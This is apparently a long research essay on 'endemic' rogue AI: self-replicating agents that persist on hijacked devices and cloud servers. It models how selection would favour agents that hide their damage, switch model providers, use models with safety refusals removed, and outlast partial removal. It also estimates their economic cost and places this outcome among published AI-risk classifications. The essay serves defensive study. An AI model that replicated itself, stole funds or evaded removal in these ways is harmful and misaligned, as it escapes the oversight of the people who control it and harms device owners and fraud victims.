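While machines are plentiful, the faster-growing type becomes more numerous, even if its copies don't last long. If there is room for 100,000 agents and each type starts with one copy, there will be about 21,000 reckless agents and fewer than 200 careful ones after five weeks. The careful type takes a little over four months to catch up, which it does because it can keep growing when free machines are too scarce for the reckless type to do so. Anything that opens up many new machines, such as a newly discovered flaw or a smaller model, could give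 the reckless type the advantage again for a while.

The third row shows that random removal, such as a routine reboot, can favor reckless agents over careful ones. It shortens a careful agent's life by a larger proportion, and it frees machines, which helps whichever type copies faster. In this example the population would fall from 75,000 careful agents to about 33,000 reckless ones, but total damage would rise if each reckless agent did more than 2.25 times as much harm as a careful one.

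If defenders remove the most harmful agents first, selection would favour mild ones, but only as far as defenders can see the harm. An agent that takes $2 a month from each of a thousand accounts may last longer than one that takes $2,000 from a single account, even though both steal the same amount in the first month. Selection would favour agents whose damage people don't notice, don't report or blame on something else.

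Competition for the same machine could also favour more harmful agents. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1994 that if one parasite strain can displace another inside the same host, selection can favour strains that do more damage than is best for their spread. Botnets already remove rivals from the devices they hijack. An agent that limited itself to a tenth of a television box's processor might lose the box to one that used all of it.

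### Parasites that live off other replicators

Rogue agents might also have parasites of their own. In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. He started with a program of 80 instructions and allowed random copying errors. Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying themselves and used a neighbour's instead.

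These parasites multiplied faster because they were shorter, but they couldn't replace their hosts completely, since they needed the hosts' code to reproduce. Immune hosts then evolved, as did hyperparasites, which used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Ray hadn't written any of these programs.

A text-file replicator could similarly live off a weight-carrying one by sending its questions to the model the other was already running. This would slow the host down, which might help defenders a little. But the text-file replicator would no longer depend on a company that could refuse to serve it, so the tightest control on text-file replicators would stop working.

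The biologists Eugene Koonin and Yuri Wolf and the physicist Mikhail Katsnelson argued in 2017 that parasites are inevitable wherever things replicate, because a state without parasites is evolutionarily unstable. If a replicator makes copying machinery that others can use, a shorter replicator that makes none can use that machinery to copy itself. Replicators can evolve defences, but these take resources away from copying. When parasites become rare, the replicators that put less into defence copy themselves faster, and parasites can then return. In living things, a barrier that kept out every parasite would also keep out useful genes from other organisms.

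The argument applies fairly well to people too, since rogue agents would be parasites on human computing. A company that cuts its security budget after several quiet years saves money, at least until the next attack. Few people would want to use the safest network, which would accept nothing from outside.

Unlike organisms, however, people can foresee this and pass laws that keep security spending up when nothing seems to be happening. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson reasoned from thought experiments about evolving replicators, which don't show how common or harmful the parasites would be. Their argument therefore gives some support to the forecast that rogue agents would persist, but very little to any forecast of how much damage they would do.

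### How incomplete removal could breed resistance

Removing most of a population can leave behind the agents that are hardest to remove. Suppose 100,000 text-file replicators all use one company's model, and one in a thousand also has a working account with a second company. When the first company blocks them all, only 100 agents survive. If those survivors double every five days, there will be 100,000 again after about 50 days, and all of them will be able to switch companies.

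Defenders sometimes have good reason to start a removal they can't finish, although some people advise against it. If there are only a few agents and they are nearly identical, there may be no resistant ones to leave behind. Waiting also gives the agents time to vary. And many of the measures that remove rogue agents, such as patches, also protect people from ordinary criminals.

A better lesson from medicine is to use several treatments together, as doctors do for HIV and tuberculosis. Suppose one agent in a thousand can survive losing its model, one in a thousand can survive losing its payment account, and the two abilities are unrelated. If defenders use both measures on the same day against 100,000 agents, there is about a 10 per cent chance that any survive. If they use one measure and wait two months before trying the other, they should expect about 100 survivors that can withstand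 both.

This calculation counts only abilities that agents already have. Unlike bacteria, which can't plan a response to an antibiotic, an agent that loses its payment account may look for another way to pay. Measures that give it time to find one, such as a slowly falling spending limit, would probably produce resistance faster than a sudden freeze. Model companies and payment firms would therefore do better to act together on an agreed date than separately as each notices the problem.

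### Why a new model could matter more than edited files

*Personality Self-Replicators* says that evolution can improve these agents only within limits set by the underlying model. The KAUST experiments give some idea of how much improvement those limits allow. With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the self-rewriting agent solved 61.4 per cent of 500 programming problems. The Decoder reports that this was the highest score for that model and put the agent among the top ten systems overall, some of which used much larger models.

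So better files can partly make up for a weaker model. But when the researchers gave the same agent the larger GPT-5, it kept the improvements it had made to its own code, and its score on a different set of 300 problems rose from 49 to 57 per cent. A rogue agent could benefit in the same way by keeping its notes when it changed models.

A text-file replicator could upgrade by changing which model it calls. Upgrading is slower for a replicator that carries its own weights, but its parent doesn't have to deliver the new ones. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could download its weights again from a public website instead of carrying them. It could presumably download a newer model the same way, if the machine had enough memory. The website could block suspicious downloads, but other sites would probably have the same file.

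One release could therefore improve most of a population within days, far faster than selection among edited files. It could also let a dying population survive. Cybernews reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in Anthropic's tests to complete the whole replication sequence. If smaller models reach its level around the end of 2026, as Zhou and Freeman project, agents that now fail on household hardware might succeed without having evolved.

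A newer model isn't always better for a replicator, though, because it may have stronger safety training and refuse to copy itself. Agents that upgraded to such a model would leave no descendants, and the population would end up consisting of agents that kept an older model or used a version with the refusals removed. Safety training could then delay the upgrade until somebody publishes an altered version.

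### Whether defenders can keep their lead

Defenders can use the best models that companies sell, while rogue agents must rely mostly on open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In August 2025, it estimated that models that can run on one good gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests, so the true gaps may be longer.

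Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap in replication itself is also a matter of months. In Palisade Research's tests, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B tried to copy itself, while Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model released about six months before the study, tried to install another model. Qwen succeeded about twice as often, but the comparison favors it because it had a much smaller model to move.

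Finding a flaw a few months before rogue agents do protects only people who use that time to fix their devices. Suppose a defender's model finds a flaw six months before any rogue agent could. If owners fix half of the remaining devices every two months, as a well-run company might, one device in eight will still be vulnerable when the agents find the flaw. If it takes two years to fix half of them, as it might with cheap television boxes in people's homes, 84 per cent will still be vulnerable. A longer lead would help the company considerably, but it would do little for the households until somebody replaced the boxes.

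How much the lead helps defenders also depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress speeds up and open-weight models stay three months behind, defenders will have a larger advantage in ability, but each new open-weight release will also improve the rogue agents more.

If progress stalled, the open-weight models would catch up within months, and defenders would no longer have better models. Even so, a bounded population could last longest under these conditions. The agents would get no more upgrades and could improve only by editing their files, while defenders would still have far more computing power, legal access to the machines and time to work through the remaining flaws. The population could still grow if engineers kept making capable models smaller, because more devices could then run them.

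The lead could also close suddenly if somebody stole or published the weights of a leading model. Such a model would need data-centre hardware, which few hijacked devices have, so relatively few rogue agents could use it. They might still do a lot of damage in the first weeks. Organizations that had already used the model to find flaws in their own systems would be much safer than those that hadn't, which is a good reason to give hospitals and small software projects early access.

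### How long a bounded state could last

Selection alone probably wouldn't turn a rogue population into one that tried to take over. It favours agents that copy themselves and avoid removal, and attacking a power grid would soon prompt many people to try to remove the agent responsible. Better models are one way a chronic problem could become one that civilization doesn't survive, but they would mostly come from outside the population.

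Selection would be more worrying if a stronger AI wanted help from agents that nobody monitors. A population that had lived with defenders for years would consist largely of agents that are good at hiding. People might see damage falling and conclude that the problem was nearly over, even though the number of agents had risen. In the example of reckless and careful agents, the careful population is 50% larger than the reckless one would be by itself. Defenders should therefore keep looking for quiet copies even when hardly anyone is complaining.

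A rogue population might be able to upgrade to an important new open-weight model twice a year. If defenders had a 95 per cent chance of containing the agents after each upgrade, the population would have about a 60 per cent chance of staying bounded for five years. At 80 per cent per upgrade, the chance would be about 11 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance per upgrade, and it would probably change as both sides learned. Early, clumsy replicators might raise it, since *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that they could serve as a rehearsal for more dangerous ones.

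If Epoch's estimated gap of six to twelve months also applies to hacking, then some time between January and July 2027 a model running on a single gaming card might be able to do what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Models on television boxes, which have much less memory, would take longer to get there. Well-defended networks would have had months to prepare, so it is reasonable to expect that a bounded population of agents could survive one such upgrade without getting out of control. The evidence is too weak to support a ten-year forecast, which would cover perhaps twenty upgrades.

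## What a permanent population would cost

Rogue agents could do a great deal of harm without destroying civilization. They would take money and computing power, and do damage in the process. People would also spend money keeping them out. If agents could pass as human, every account, payment and message might need proof of who was behind it, which would make the internet less open and people less trusting online.

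The agents themselves could take fairly little. If a million of them each needed $20 a day to keep running, slightly less than the daily cost of the cheapest suitable chip in Palisade Research's study, they would have to bring in $7.3 billion a year, or less than a dollar per person alive. Agents on hijacked devices would take electricity instead. Suppose each copy runs across 15 television boxes and adds five watts to each box's power use. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a million copies would add roughly $100 million a year to household bills.

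The damage rogue AIs cause could far exceed what they take. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson, Barton and colleagues compare online criminals to thieves who strip the lead from a church roof, earning a handful of cash and leaving a repair bill of tens of thousands. In British government figures from 2005, the average robber took £109, while the victim's medical care, lost work and distress came to more than £4,500.

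Some damage can't be measured properly in money. Criminals used to avoid attacks that could physically hurt people, but *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) reports that they now commonly disrupt essential services such as hospitals, sometimes with fatal results. A rogue agent that locked a hospital's records for a ransom could also cause deaths.

### Why protection can cost more than theft

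Anderson and colleagues found that for old frauds, such as cheating on taxes, prevention and enforcement cost much less than the criminals take. But for crimes that exist only because of the internet, such as selling fake antivirus software, the criminals earned perhaps a couple of dollars a year per citizen, while the indirect and defence costs were at least ten times that. The largest of these costs was cleaning up infected computers.

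One reason is that every company pays for patches and filters, including the many that nobody would have attacked, while only infected companies pay for a clean-up. The study cites a report that whenever Google updated the core software on its employees' workstations, restarting them cost over $1 million in lost work. This spending doesn't fall much when attacks become rarer, because nobody knows which company will be attacked next.

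High spending on defence isn't necessarily wasteful, since it may be why the thefts are small. Spending $10 billion on filters is worthwhile if it cuts fraud from $50 billion to $1 billion, even though the spending is then ten times the remaining loss. Anderson and colleagues still recommended spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and far more on catching criminals.

That advice would be hard to follow with rogue agents, because they have no operator to arrest. Police could pursue people who release them, but defenders might have to rely mostly on the expensive kind of protection against agents already at large.

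Lost trust is the hardest cost to measure and might be the largest. Anderson and colleagues put fraud in online card payments at $4.2 billion worldwide in 2010. They estimated that fear of payment fraud among customers and merchants prevented about $30 billion in business, though they marked the estimates for both groups as highly uncertain.

Agents that could pass as people would give everyone more reason to be wary. Suppose five billion people each spent one minute a day proving who they were. At $5 an hour, their time would be worth about $150 billion a year, some 20 times what the million agents take. Identity checks could also prevent someone without official papers from opening an account, and a dissident might not dare to write under a verified name.

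Anderson and colleagues also worried that malware would push people towards locked-down devices, on which a company decides what software can run, and that this might eventually reduce innovation. But identity checks and locked-down devices would also stop a lot of ordinary fraud, so not all of their cost should be attributed to rogue agents.

### What spam costs for every dollar it earns

Junk email provides the clearest measurement of such an imbalance. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $1 for every $100 that spam cost other people.

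The revenue figure comes from computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' operations. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) explains that the cost figure combines spending on technology with the burden on users from messages that get past the filters. That post, by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, puts the spammers' benefit at about $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67. But the costs are American and the revenue is worldwide, so a ratio that counted everyone's costs would be considerably higher. The value of a few seconds of a person's attention is also debatable.

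Anderson and colleagues give a second example. The botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion preventing spam. If the rest of the spam earned money at the same rate, prevention alone cost over 120 times what the spammers made. This is close to Rao and Reiley's ratio, but their revenue figure is about 25 times as high, so the two estimates agree less than they appear to. Part of the difference may be because Rao and Reiley also count merchants' revenue.

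Spam is an extreme case because a spammer can annoy a million people for almost nothing. For car theft, Rao and Reiley's ratio is only about 7 to 30. A rogue agent that sent scam messages in bulk would be more like a spammer, and one that emptied a few bank accounts would be more like a car thief.

### How much cybercrime costs

Published totals for the cost of cybercrime differ so widely that they can support almost any view of rogue AI. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) puts the cost for 2025 at $10.5 trillion, nearly 9 per cent of world output. The figure comes from Cybersecurity Ventures, which publishes research and news about the security industry.

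Warner (2021), an academic, harshly criticized an earlier claim of $6 trillion by the same firm. In *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you* he reports that the firm started its calculation from $3 trillion, a number it took from a single Microsoft blog post. The security company McAfee also gave a doubtful figure. In 2009 its chief executive announced $1 trillion in losses from cybercrime, and SecurityWeek's *When Public Relations Departments Do Cybercrime Research* (2012) reports that President Obama used the figure in a speech. McAfee later cut its estimate to $300 billion, according to Morgan (2020) in *McAfee Vastly Underestimates The Cost Of Cybercrime*. Morgan, who edits Cybersecurity Ventures' publications, thinks the original figure was right.

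*Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), a technical report from the research organization GovAI, gives a much lower and better-supported estimate. It puts losses at about $200 billion a year for individuals and another $200 billion for businesses, with defence spending additional. The figures come from surveys of victims, which include crimes not reported to the police. But the surveys covered only British businesses and American individuals, so the totals depend on how well those losses represent the rest of the world.

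The GovAI estimate also leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. These losses could make the true cost much higher, but they would have to be more than ten times as large as all the costs the estimate includes to bring the total to $10.5 trillion.

Anderson and colleagues refused to give a total, because adding a few solid figures to many rough guesses would mislead people. They estimated many global figures from British ones by assuming that Britain accounted for 5 per cent of the world total, and claimed only that their orders of magnitude were right. But their conclusions have held up well. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a follow-up by much the same group, found that the new computer crimes still cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, and that defending against the botnets and other platforms behind online crime cost tens of dollars.

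*Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019), a talk by one of the researchers, stresses that this happened even though phones had replaced many PCs and services had moved to the cloud. It also gives a good reason to distrust early reports of damage. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first estimated its losses from one attack at $255 million and later lowered the estimate to $84 million.

### When the damage is larger than the spending

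Invasive species show the opposite pattern. IPBES put their cost at more than $423 billion in 2019, about half a per cent of world output. According to Science Times (2023), 92 per cent of that was harm to nature and people, and the other 8 per cent was spending on managing invasions.

IPBES's *The role of businesses in the management and governance of biological invasions* calls this total a likely gross underestimate and rates the evidence "established but incomplete". Many species and countries have no cost studies, and the extinction of a bird species is hard to price.

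The two patterns probably differ because of who suffers the damage. A bank that loses money to fraud can buy better security. A fishing village whose lake fills with water hyacinth often can't afford to clear it, and nobody else has to. Rogue agents could produce either pattern. If they ran mainly on cloud servers and attacked banks, most of the cost would be spending on defence. If they ran on neglected household devices, people might spend very little and put up with the damage.

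### Working out the bill for a million agents

Multiplying the agents' $7.3 billion by Rao and Reiley's ratios gives a first estimate of the yearly cost to everyone else. The last column is based on an assumed world output of about $120 trillion a year.

| Ratio of social cost to takings | Yearly cost | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (car theft, low) | $51 billion | 0.04% |
| 30 (car theft, high) | $219 billion | 0.18% |
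| 100 (spam) | $730 billion | 0.6% |

Civilization could bear even the highest of these costs, which is in the range Dario Amodei gave for a persistent botnet. But it is also more than the total losses in the GovAI estimate. That is suspicious, because $7.3 billion is less than 2 per cent of those losses.

A different method gives a much smaller estimate. Suppose victims lose twice what the agents gain, or about $15 billion a year, and the world's security spending rises in proportion to losses. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* mentions market estimates of more than $300 billion for 2024, although it calls the growth forecasts in this field largely unsupported. If $300 billion of spending accompanies $400 billion of losses, another $15 billion of losses would add about $11 billion of spending. The total would be around $26 billion a year, or 0.02 per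 cent of world output.

The two methods differ mainly in how they treat existing defences. The spam ratio includes the full cost of filters that people would need even with half as much spam. A million rogue agents would arrive after the world had bought most of its protection against human criminals, so the extra cost should be closer to $26 billion than to $730 billion. The important exception would be a new defence that everyone had to use. Adding the minute of identity checks, at $150 billion, would raise the lower estimate to about $176 billion, nearly all of it from people's response to the agents.

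The result of the simple calculation depends most on the size of the population. Raising the ratio from 7 to 100 multiplies the cost by about 14, and raising the agents' daily needs from $2 to $50 multiplies it by 25. But the population could be 10,000 or 10 million, a thousandfold difference, and nobody has good evidence for choosing between them. At the spam ratio, 10,000 agents would cost $7.3 billion a year and 10 million would cost $7.3 trillion, or 6 per cent of world output.

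The calculation also assumes that the agents steal all the money they take in. If they earned 70 per cent of it through useful work, their customers would get something in return, and the spam ratio should apply only to the remaining $2.2 billion. That would cut the highest figure in the table to about $219 billion. But the useful work would still do harm if it ran on hijacked machines.

### Who would pay

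Rich countries would probably bear the highest cost in dollars, because they buy most of the security products and have the most money to steal. Poorer countries could still lose a larger share of their income. A $200 theft is 0.4 per cent of a $50,000 annual income, but 10 per cent of a $2,000 one.

Speakers of less common languages used to have a little protection from online fraud. Doyle and Moschetta explain that criminal groups concentrated on widely spoken languages such as English, Mandarin and Spanish, but that generative AI now lets them write convincing messages for countries where such scams had rarely worked. Rogue agents could also target people in these countries, where banks and police have had less practice with online fraud.

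Poorer countries might also supply more of the machines. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which criminals charged $130 to infect a thousand computers in the United States and as little as $3 in China. An American computer was presumably worth more because its owner had more to steal. An agent that needs only a processor would have less reason than a human fraudster to prefer rich countries. Slow connections would limit this shift toward poorer countries for agents that have to copy several gigabytes to replicate.

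Replacing infected devices could be cheap. A million copies that each used 15 television boxes would occupy 15 million boxes. At the $55 that Anthropic's researchers paid for each of theirs, new ones would cost $825 million, a small part of even the lowest estimate. But the owners would have little reason to pay for other people's safety, so wealthy governments could sensibly fund replacements abroad, provided the new boxes were more secure and somebody could find the old ones.

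Without such help, the cost could become a diplomatic problem. Doyle and Moschetta point out that cybercrime already causes tension between the victims' countries and those the criminals operate from. A country that rogue agents operate from might simply have a lot of old equipment. It would have done nothing to the victims, but they might still demand that it disconnect its citizens' devices.

### Whether the cost would grow

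Payment fraud has grown roughly in line with payments. Between the 2012 and 2019 studies, its value more than doubled, but payments grew even faster, so its share fell slightly. If the cost of rogue agents also kept pace with the economy, $26 billion a year would double in about 24 years at 3 per cent growth without taking a larger share of income.

Invasive species are a more worrying model. Their documented cost has quadrupled every ten years since 1970, according to IPBES, which is about 15 per cent growth a year. Some of that rise may come from researchers documenting more of the damage, but trade also keeps carrying species to new places, and few leave once established. At that rate, the cost would rise from $423 billion in 2019 to almost $7 trillion in 2039.

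Costs can also fall when what criminals steal gets cheaper. Clayton reports that worldwide telecoms fraud dropped from $40 billion in the 2012 study to $29.2 billion, partly because phone calls had become cheap. Computing is getting cheaper too, but that might not reduce the cost of rogue agents, since the same thefts would then support more of them.

Agents that steal money would probably cost a fairly steady share of the economy, because banks and payment firms lose money when fraud rises and can act to reduce it. The costs of agents on household devices, like those of invasive species, could rise faster than the economy for as long as people kept connecting insecure devices and nobody had to remove the old ones.

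### What weak agents might be good for

*Personality Self-Replicators* suggests a population of clumsy agents might also have a benefit, as a rehearsal for larger threats. Hosting companies, model companies and payment firms could find out whether their plans worked while mistakes still did limited damage. If the population cost $26 billion a year for four years and lowered the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, it would roughly pay for itself. But companies could get much of the same practice from planned exercises, which cost far less and involve no theft.

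Attacks can also make systems stronger. Clayton credits better analysis and chip-and-PIN cards with helping to keep payment fraud from growing as fast as payments. That happened because banks were losing money and could change the cards. The Conficker worm, by contrast, lasted for years on computers whose owners had little reason to notice it. Rogue agents would probably lead to better security at banks and cloud companies long before they led to better security in homes.

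The commenter on that essay who expected replicators to fill every niche also thought incompetent ones could be useful. They would take the easiest gains, such as badly protected cryptocurrency, and waste most of the money on running their own models, leaving less for a more capable replicator that arrived later. If no weak ones came first, the capable one might spread much faster, among people with no experience of such things. The essay's author agreed that there could be some upsides, including early warning, but thought the direct harm was clearer and that there were more benign ways to remove the easy gains.

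The author's argument is the stronger one here. Once a weak agent has emptied a wallet, a stronger agent can't take anything from it until the owner refills it. But a stronger agent can still take over a hijacked television box, just as botnets already remove rivals from devices they want. Weak agents would also give regular business to hosts and token exchanges that don't check their customers, and a stronger agent could use those services too. It would be safer to pay security researchers to find badly protected wallets and warn their owners than to let weak agents empty them.

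### Growing used to the problem

People might stop noticing a cost they could afford. Anderson and colleagues say filtering has worked so well that most citizens no longer think about spam the way they think about terrorism, even though spam costs internet providers and users billions. They also note that online criminals receive shorter sentences than burglars, probably because their crimes feel impersonal. Most of these criminals try hard to stay unnoticed, and selection would favour rogue agents that were just as hard to notice.

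Slow growth makes a problem easier to ignore. The cost of invasive species has risen greatly since 1970, but a rise of 15 per cent in any single year is unlikely to cause alarm. FAO's *Invasive Alien Species Pose Major Global Threats to Nature* calls the threat "underappreciated, underestimated, and often unacknowledged".

Becoming less anxious would be reasonable if the agents stayed the same, because treating every clumsy scam as the start of a takeover would waste money and cause needless worry. But a more capable kind of agent could appear among thousands of familiar ones, and staff who delete copies all day might delete it without examining it.

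Defenders could guard against this cheaply by examining a random sample of the copies that are removed. Suppose hosting companies remove 10,000 copies a week, and 20 of them belong to a new and much more capable type. If investigators examined a random tenth of the 10,000, they would have about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. They would still have to recognise it, and somebody would have to keep paying for the examinations through years in which investigators found nothing new.

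## Where this outcome fits in classifications of AI futures

People who classify AI futures mostly want to know who ends up in control or how bad the worst disasters could be. Endemic rogue AI is hard to place on either basis, because people stay in control and the lower estimate of the damage from a million agents, about $26 billion a year, is far short of a catastrophe. Several well-known classifications leave it out, but one of the oldest has a clear place for it, and a recent set of scenarios mentions something very similar in a single sentence.

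### Scope and severity

Endemic rogue AI has a clear place in a grid that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up for risks of every kind. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) rates each risk by scope and severity. Scope can be one person, one region or group, the whole world, many generations, or nearly all future generations. Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. A crushing harm kills people or permanently and drastically worsens their lives. Existential risks are those that would be crushing for nearly all future generations.

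A rogue population that lasted a decade would be global in scope and endurable in severity. If it lasted for centuries, its scope would widen, but it would still be endurable. These labels fit imperfectly because the harm would be very uneven. Spread over everyone alive, $26 billion a year is about $3 per person, which most people would never notice, but a patient who died because an agent had locked a hospital's records would have suffered a crushing harm.

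Bostrom also divides existential catastrophes into four classes, and endemic rogue AI fits these much less easily. In the first, humanity dies out. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. In the third, it reaches maturity in an irreparably flawed form. In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects. Only permanent stagnation could describe endemic rogue AI that people survive, and only if the drain it caused never ended and held back progress a great deal.

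A more recent classification, made specifically for AI, has a gap where this outcome would fall. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reprints Bostrom's grid but uses its own severity scale. Local harms are contained and affect up to hundreds of thousands of people. Catastrophic harms are widespread and affect roughly 10 per cent of the world's population, but recovery is still possible. Existential harms rule out recovery. If a million agents ran on 15 million hijacked television boxes, and each box were in a household of four, the agents would affect 60 million people around the world. That is too many for a local harm but, at less than 1 per cent of humanity, too few for a catastrophic one.

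Counting the people affected also overrates harms that are mild but widespread. Spam reaches far more than a tenth of humanity, but nobody would put it in the same category as the Black Death, which is one of Grey and Segerie's examples of a catastrophe.

Grey and Segerie also sort risks by who or what is mainly responsible. People cause misuse, AI systems with the wrong goals cause misalignment, and systemic risks come from the way AI fits into society. A rogue population could begin as misuse, when a hobbyist releases an agent. Years later, its descendants might be doing things he never intended, on devices that nobody feels responsible for cleaning. The population would then fit all three categories. Grey and Segerie accept that such overlaps are common, and cite a review of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many didn't fit any single category.

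The later classification omits this outcome even though Segerie had co-written the 2024 argument that reliable replication would make loss of control permanent. The classification lists autonomous replication as a dangerous capability, alongside deception and power seeking, but has no entry for the long-term state of a world in which many AIs have replicated autonomously.

### Who ends up in control

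*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark. A superintelligent AI exists in eight of them. It might rule kindly, stay hidden while it looks after people, work for the humans who confine it, keep people in something like a zoo, or kill them. In the other four, nobody builds one because people live contentedly without it, a surveillance state bans the research, society gives up advanced technology, or humanity destroys itself first.

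These futures differ mostly in who has power over whom. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey*, which is based on the twelve scenarios, asks who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. The existence of rogue agents that nobody controls, and that control nothing important, doesn't answer that question.

Rogue agents could still exist in some of the worlds Tegmark (2017) describes in *Life 3.0*. In the scenario he names Gatekeeper, people build a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent another one while interfering as little as possible. It wouldn't try to stop people from causing great suffering or even from going extinct. Presumably it would also ignore a few million scamming agents and stop only those that came close to superintelligence. A rogue population might last longer there than anywhere else, because the superintelligence would keep it from becoming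 dangerous enough to provoke a serious effort to remove it. In other scenarios of Tegmark's, a surveillance state would probably remove the agents, and a society without computers would have nowhere for them to run.

The outcome is also missing because many writers expect one side to win decisively. Tegmark briefly considers a world in which rival groups each have their own confined superintelligence. He thinks it "might prove rather unstable and short-lived", since whoever seemed to be ahead would be tempted to strike first, and the war might leave only one superintelligence. He limits the rest of that discussion to a single AI. His argument is plausible for systems that could win such a war, but it doesn't apply to weak agents. Rival botnets have fought over the same devices for years without any of them winning.

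*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, also describes a contest with a winner. In one ending, the companies keep racing and AI systems kill nearly everyone. In the other, the companies slow down and build an AI they can trust, which leaves a small committee with enormous power. Neither ending has a lasting rogue population, though the scenario raises the possibility early on, when the fictional company's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* develops that possibility, but its endemic phase is a middle stage rather than the final outcome.

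Classifications that focus on final outcomes tend to leave out the years before them. Tegmark was considering the coming millennia, and thirty years of rogue AI would be a tiny part of that period, although it would last for most of a person's working life.

### The AI's intelligence and the speed of the disaster

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort catastrophes by the AI's level of intelligence. They argue that different kinds of catastrophe are most likely at each level, so each stage of AI development needs different safety measures.

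Endemic rogue AI fits this scheme badly, partly because the scheme covers only global catastrophes. The population also wouldn't stay at one level. If its agents replaced their model with a better one, it could move up within days, with the same hosts, wallets and notes as before. One population would then count as two separate dangers under the scheme. That could help defenders, who would need to prepare for the second danger while still dealing with the first.

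The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh sorts existential risks by how they unfold. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as an AI takeover. An accumulative risk is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

The accumulative kind of disaster is the closest match for rogue AI in these classifications, but it requires the damage to build up. Suppose rogue agents reduce society's ability to cope with shocks by 1 per cent each year. If people restore as much as is lost, the damage doesn't accumulate, and the agents could continue for centuries without causing a collapse. If people restore only half of each year's loss, society will have lost about 22 per cent of that ability after 50 years. An endemic population of rogue agents could lead to either result, because a steady number of agents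 doesn't imply a steady level of damage.

Grey and Segerie use the same division for systemic risks. They list five accumulative risks: erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, lock-in of present values, and enfeeblement, meaning people lose abilities because they depend on AI. Rogue agents that passed as human would add to the erosion of shared knowledge, but the list has no separate entry for them.

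### Ten endings and a passing mention

In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published a larger set of scenarios called *The future of AI*. It sorts futures by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and by whether one developer or many lead it, and has five main scenarios with two endings each.

Rogue agents appear in Take-off, the fastest of the five scenarios. By 2029 "a growing number of rogue agents roam freely online", released by curious users. In one of its endings, most people are prospering by 2032, AI systems run much of the economy, and rogue AIs seeking more computing power remain in conflict with the AIs that still look after people. The scenario covers this conflict in one sentence and doesn't specify whether the number of rogue AIs is steady. Still, a lasting conflict that doesn't stop people from prospering is close to an endemic condition.

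An ending called Decentralised mayhem resembles life with endemic rogue AI even more closely. Around the end of 2027, researchers remove the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, and criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. Small firms have to buy protection from AI companies, governments teach people to recognise scams, and by 2029 the world has settled into "constant vigilance". But people are directing these agents, so most of them aren't rogue. AI progress in this scenario has also been fairly slow, which would give a bounded rogue population its best chance of lasting.

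CFG's account of how it chose its scenarios makes the omission easy to understand. The researchers reduced a long list of factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether powerful open-weight models are available, then narrowed the 512 possible combinations of answers to about ten stories. None of the questions is about self-replication. The researchers also deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption, which is the main component of a chronic drain.

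One of the nine questions is whether safeguards can prevent large-scale misuse, which CFG defines partly as more than $100 billion in economic damage. At $26 billion a year, rogue agents would do that much damage in less than four years, but thresholds designed for disasters often miss steady losses like this because no single attack has to come near the threshold.

| Classification | What it sorts by | Place for endemic rogue AI |
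|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's grid | Scope and severity | A clear slot: global or longer, and endurable |
| Bostrom's four classes | How humanity loses its potential | Only as permanent stagnation |
| Grey and Segerie | Cause and severity | Fits badly, between local and catastrophic |
| Tegmark's twelve scenarios | Mostly, who has power | Absent, but possible under a Gatekeeper |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | The AI's level of intelligence | Fits badly, since the level can change |
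| Kasirzadeh | Sudden or gradual disaster | Fits only if the damage builds up |
| *AI 2027* | Whether developers race or slow down | Absent from both endings |
| CFG | Speed and centralisation | Background detail in one ending |

The gaps in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because the groups that wrote these classifications read and advise one another, so an idea that one group overlooks is likely to be missing from the next group's work too. For example, members of the AI Futures Project gave CFG feedback on its drafts, and Grey and Segerie summarise *AI 2027* in an appendix.

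### Outcome or background condition

There is a good reason to leave rogue AI out of a classification of outcomes: an outcome should describe how things turned out, and a rogue population is compatible with very different futures. In CFG's Take-off scenario, for example, the same rogue agents are online before both endings. In one ending, people prosper. In the other, AIs that had seemed obedient kill political leaders, take over, and eventually confine humanity to protected zones. The rogue agents don't cause that takeover, and someone who knew only that they existed couldn't tell which ending was coming.

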